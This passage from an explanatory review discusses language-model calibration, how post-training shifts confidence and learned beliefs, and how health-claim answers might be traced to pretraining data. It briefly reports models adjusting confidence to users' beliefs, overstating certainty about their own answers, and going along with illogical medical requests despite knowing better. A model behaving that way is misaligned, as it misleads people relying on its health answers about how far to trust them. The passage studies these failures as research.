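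Models are poorly calibrated partly because they have more confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Their confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the measure, than when the prompt attributed the same answer to a user. A chatbot that has just told a parent that probiotics work may therefore be overconfident when the parent asks how sure it is. Attributing the answer to the user reduced the error without retraining.

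*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes some of the damage to calibration to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Training on human preferences can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to the user's beliefs.

The experiment by Igoe and colleagues showed that post-training doesn't have to harm calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), additional supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning gave a calibration error of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version given more reinforcement learning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing, which trains a model to assign a little probability to every alternative, reduced the harm to calibration from instruction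 tuning with little loss of accuracy.

Good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on contested health claims. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that pretrained models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions, and attributes this to training them to predict text. Most texts are right about ordinary facts, so a model that matches its training text is also well calibrated about those facts. But if most documents state a myth as fact, such as the one about fluoridated water, a model can match its training text and still be poorly calibrated about whether the claim is true. Developers may therefore need to do more than preserve the pretrained model's confidence.

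### What post-training does to learned beliefs

Post-training can also change whether a model's answers reflect what it has learned. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared linear probes of six pretrained models and their post-trained versions with the models' own answers. One test asked whether statements, including negated ones, were true. The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models answered poorly until post-training fixed the problem. Testing only those pretrained models' answers would have underestimated what they had learned.

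Post-training had the opposite effect when the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The models' answers got worse on average, although the probes again separated the two kinds of text well. When Laubrock also told the models how common AI-written texts were in the set, most pretrained models adjusted their answers too little and most post-trained models adjusted too much. In another experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labeled examples to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

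An experiment on source weighting that tests only the final assistant could miss a real improvement in what the model learned from pretraining. Post-training could also correct the same myth in two models with very different pretraining data, which would make filtering the data look useless.

A model may also make a health claim that conflicts with its own medical knowledge because a user asked for it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* shows that models do not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognize the flaw. Training a model to be more likely to refuse such requests would reduce its false health claims without changing that knowledge.

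### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Developers of commercial chatbots can also give the model instructions for medical questions in a system prompt, block some requests, or filter answers before they reach the patient. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of this process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given answer. His audit covered political questions, but the same problem applies to health. He also found that two releases of Grok treated conservative and liberal users differently on abortion, so a result for one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next.

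Web search can have an even larger effect. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot differed by 32 percentage points in how often they supported false claims when given the most leading requests. Both relied on GPT-4, so they shared much of their pretraining. Search may not explain the whole difference, because Microsoft may also have changed the model or its instructions. But a search engine ranks sources in its own way, so a chatbot with search could favor reputable health sites even if its pretraining gave every source equal weight.

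To trace an answer to its pretraining data, researchers need a model with a public corpus and public versions from before and after post-training. OLMo 3 is probably the best choice. Its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), documents each stage of training, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. One is the base model, which was trained on 6 trillion tokens of the Dolma 3 Mix corpus and then went through two smaller training stages. Three are successive versions of a model that reasons before it answers, and three are of an ordinary assistant. The remaining six come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so researchers can study the effect of reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. OLMo 2 and Apertus also have public training data and both pretrained and post-trained versions.

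With these models, researchers could estimate the support ratio for a health claim in the corpus, measure the base model's probability of endorsing it, and track that probability through each later stage. They would need new counts for OLMo 3, because the ratios from Jia and colleagues come from an earlier version of Dolma. If the base model endorsed the vaccine claim about as often as the text in its corpus did, and the final assistant firmly rejected it, the rejection would be due to post-training. But all 13 versions of OLMo 3 had the same pretraining, so comparing them can't show what a model would have learned from a corpus with different source weights.
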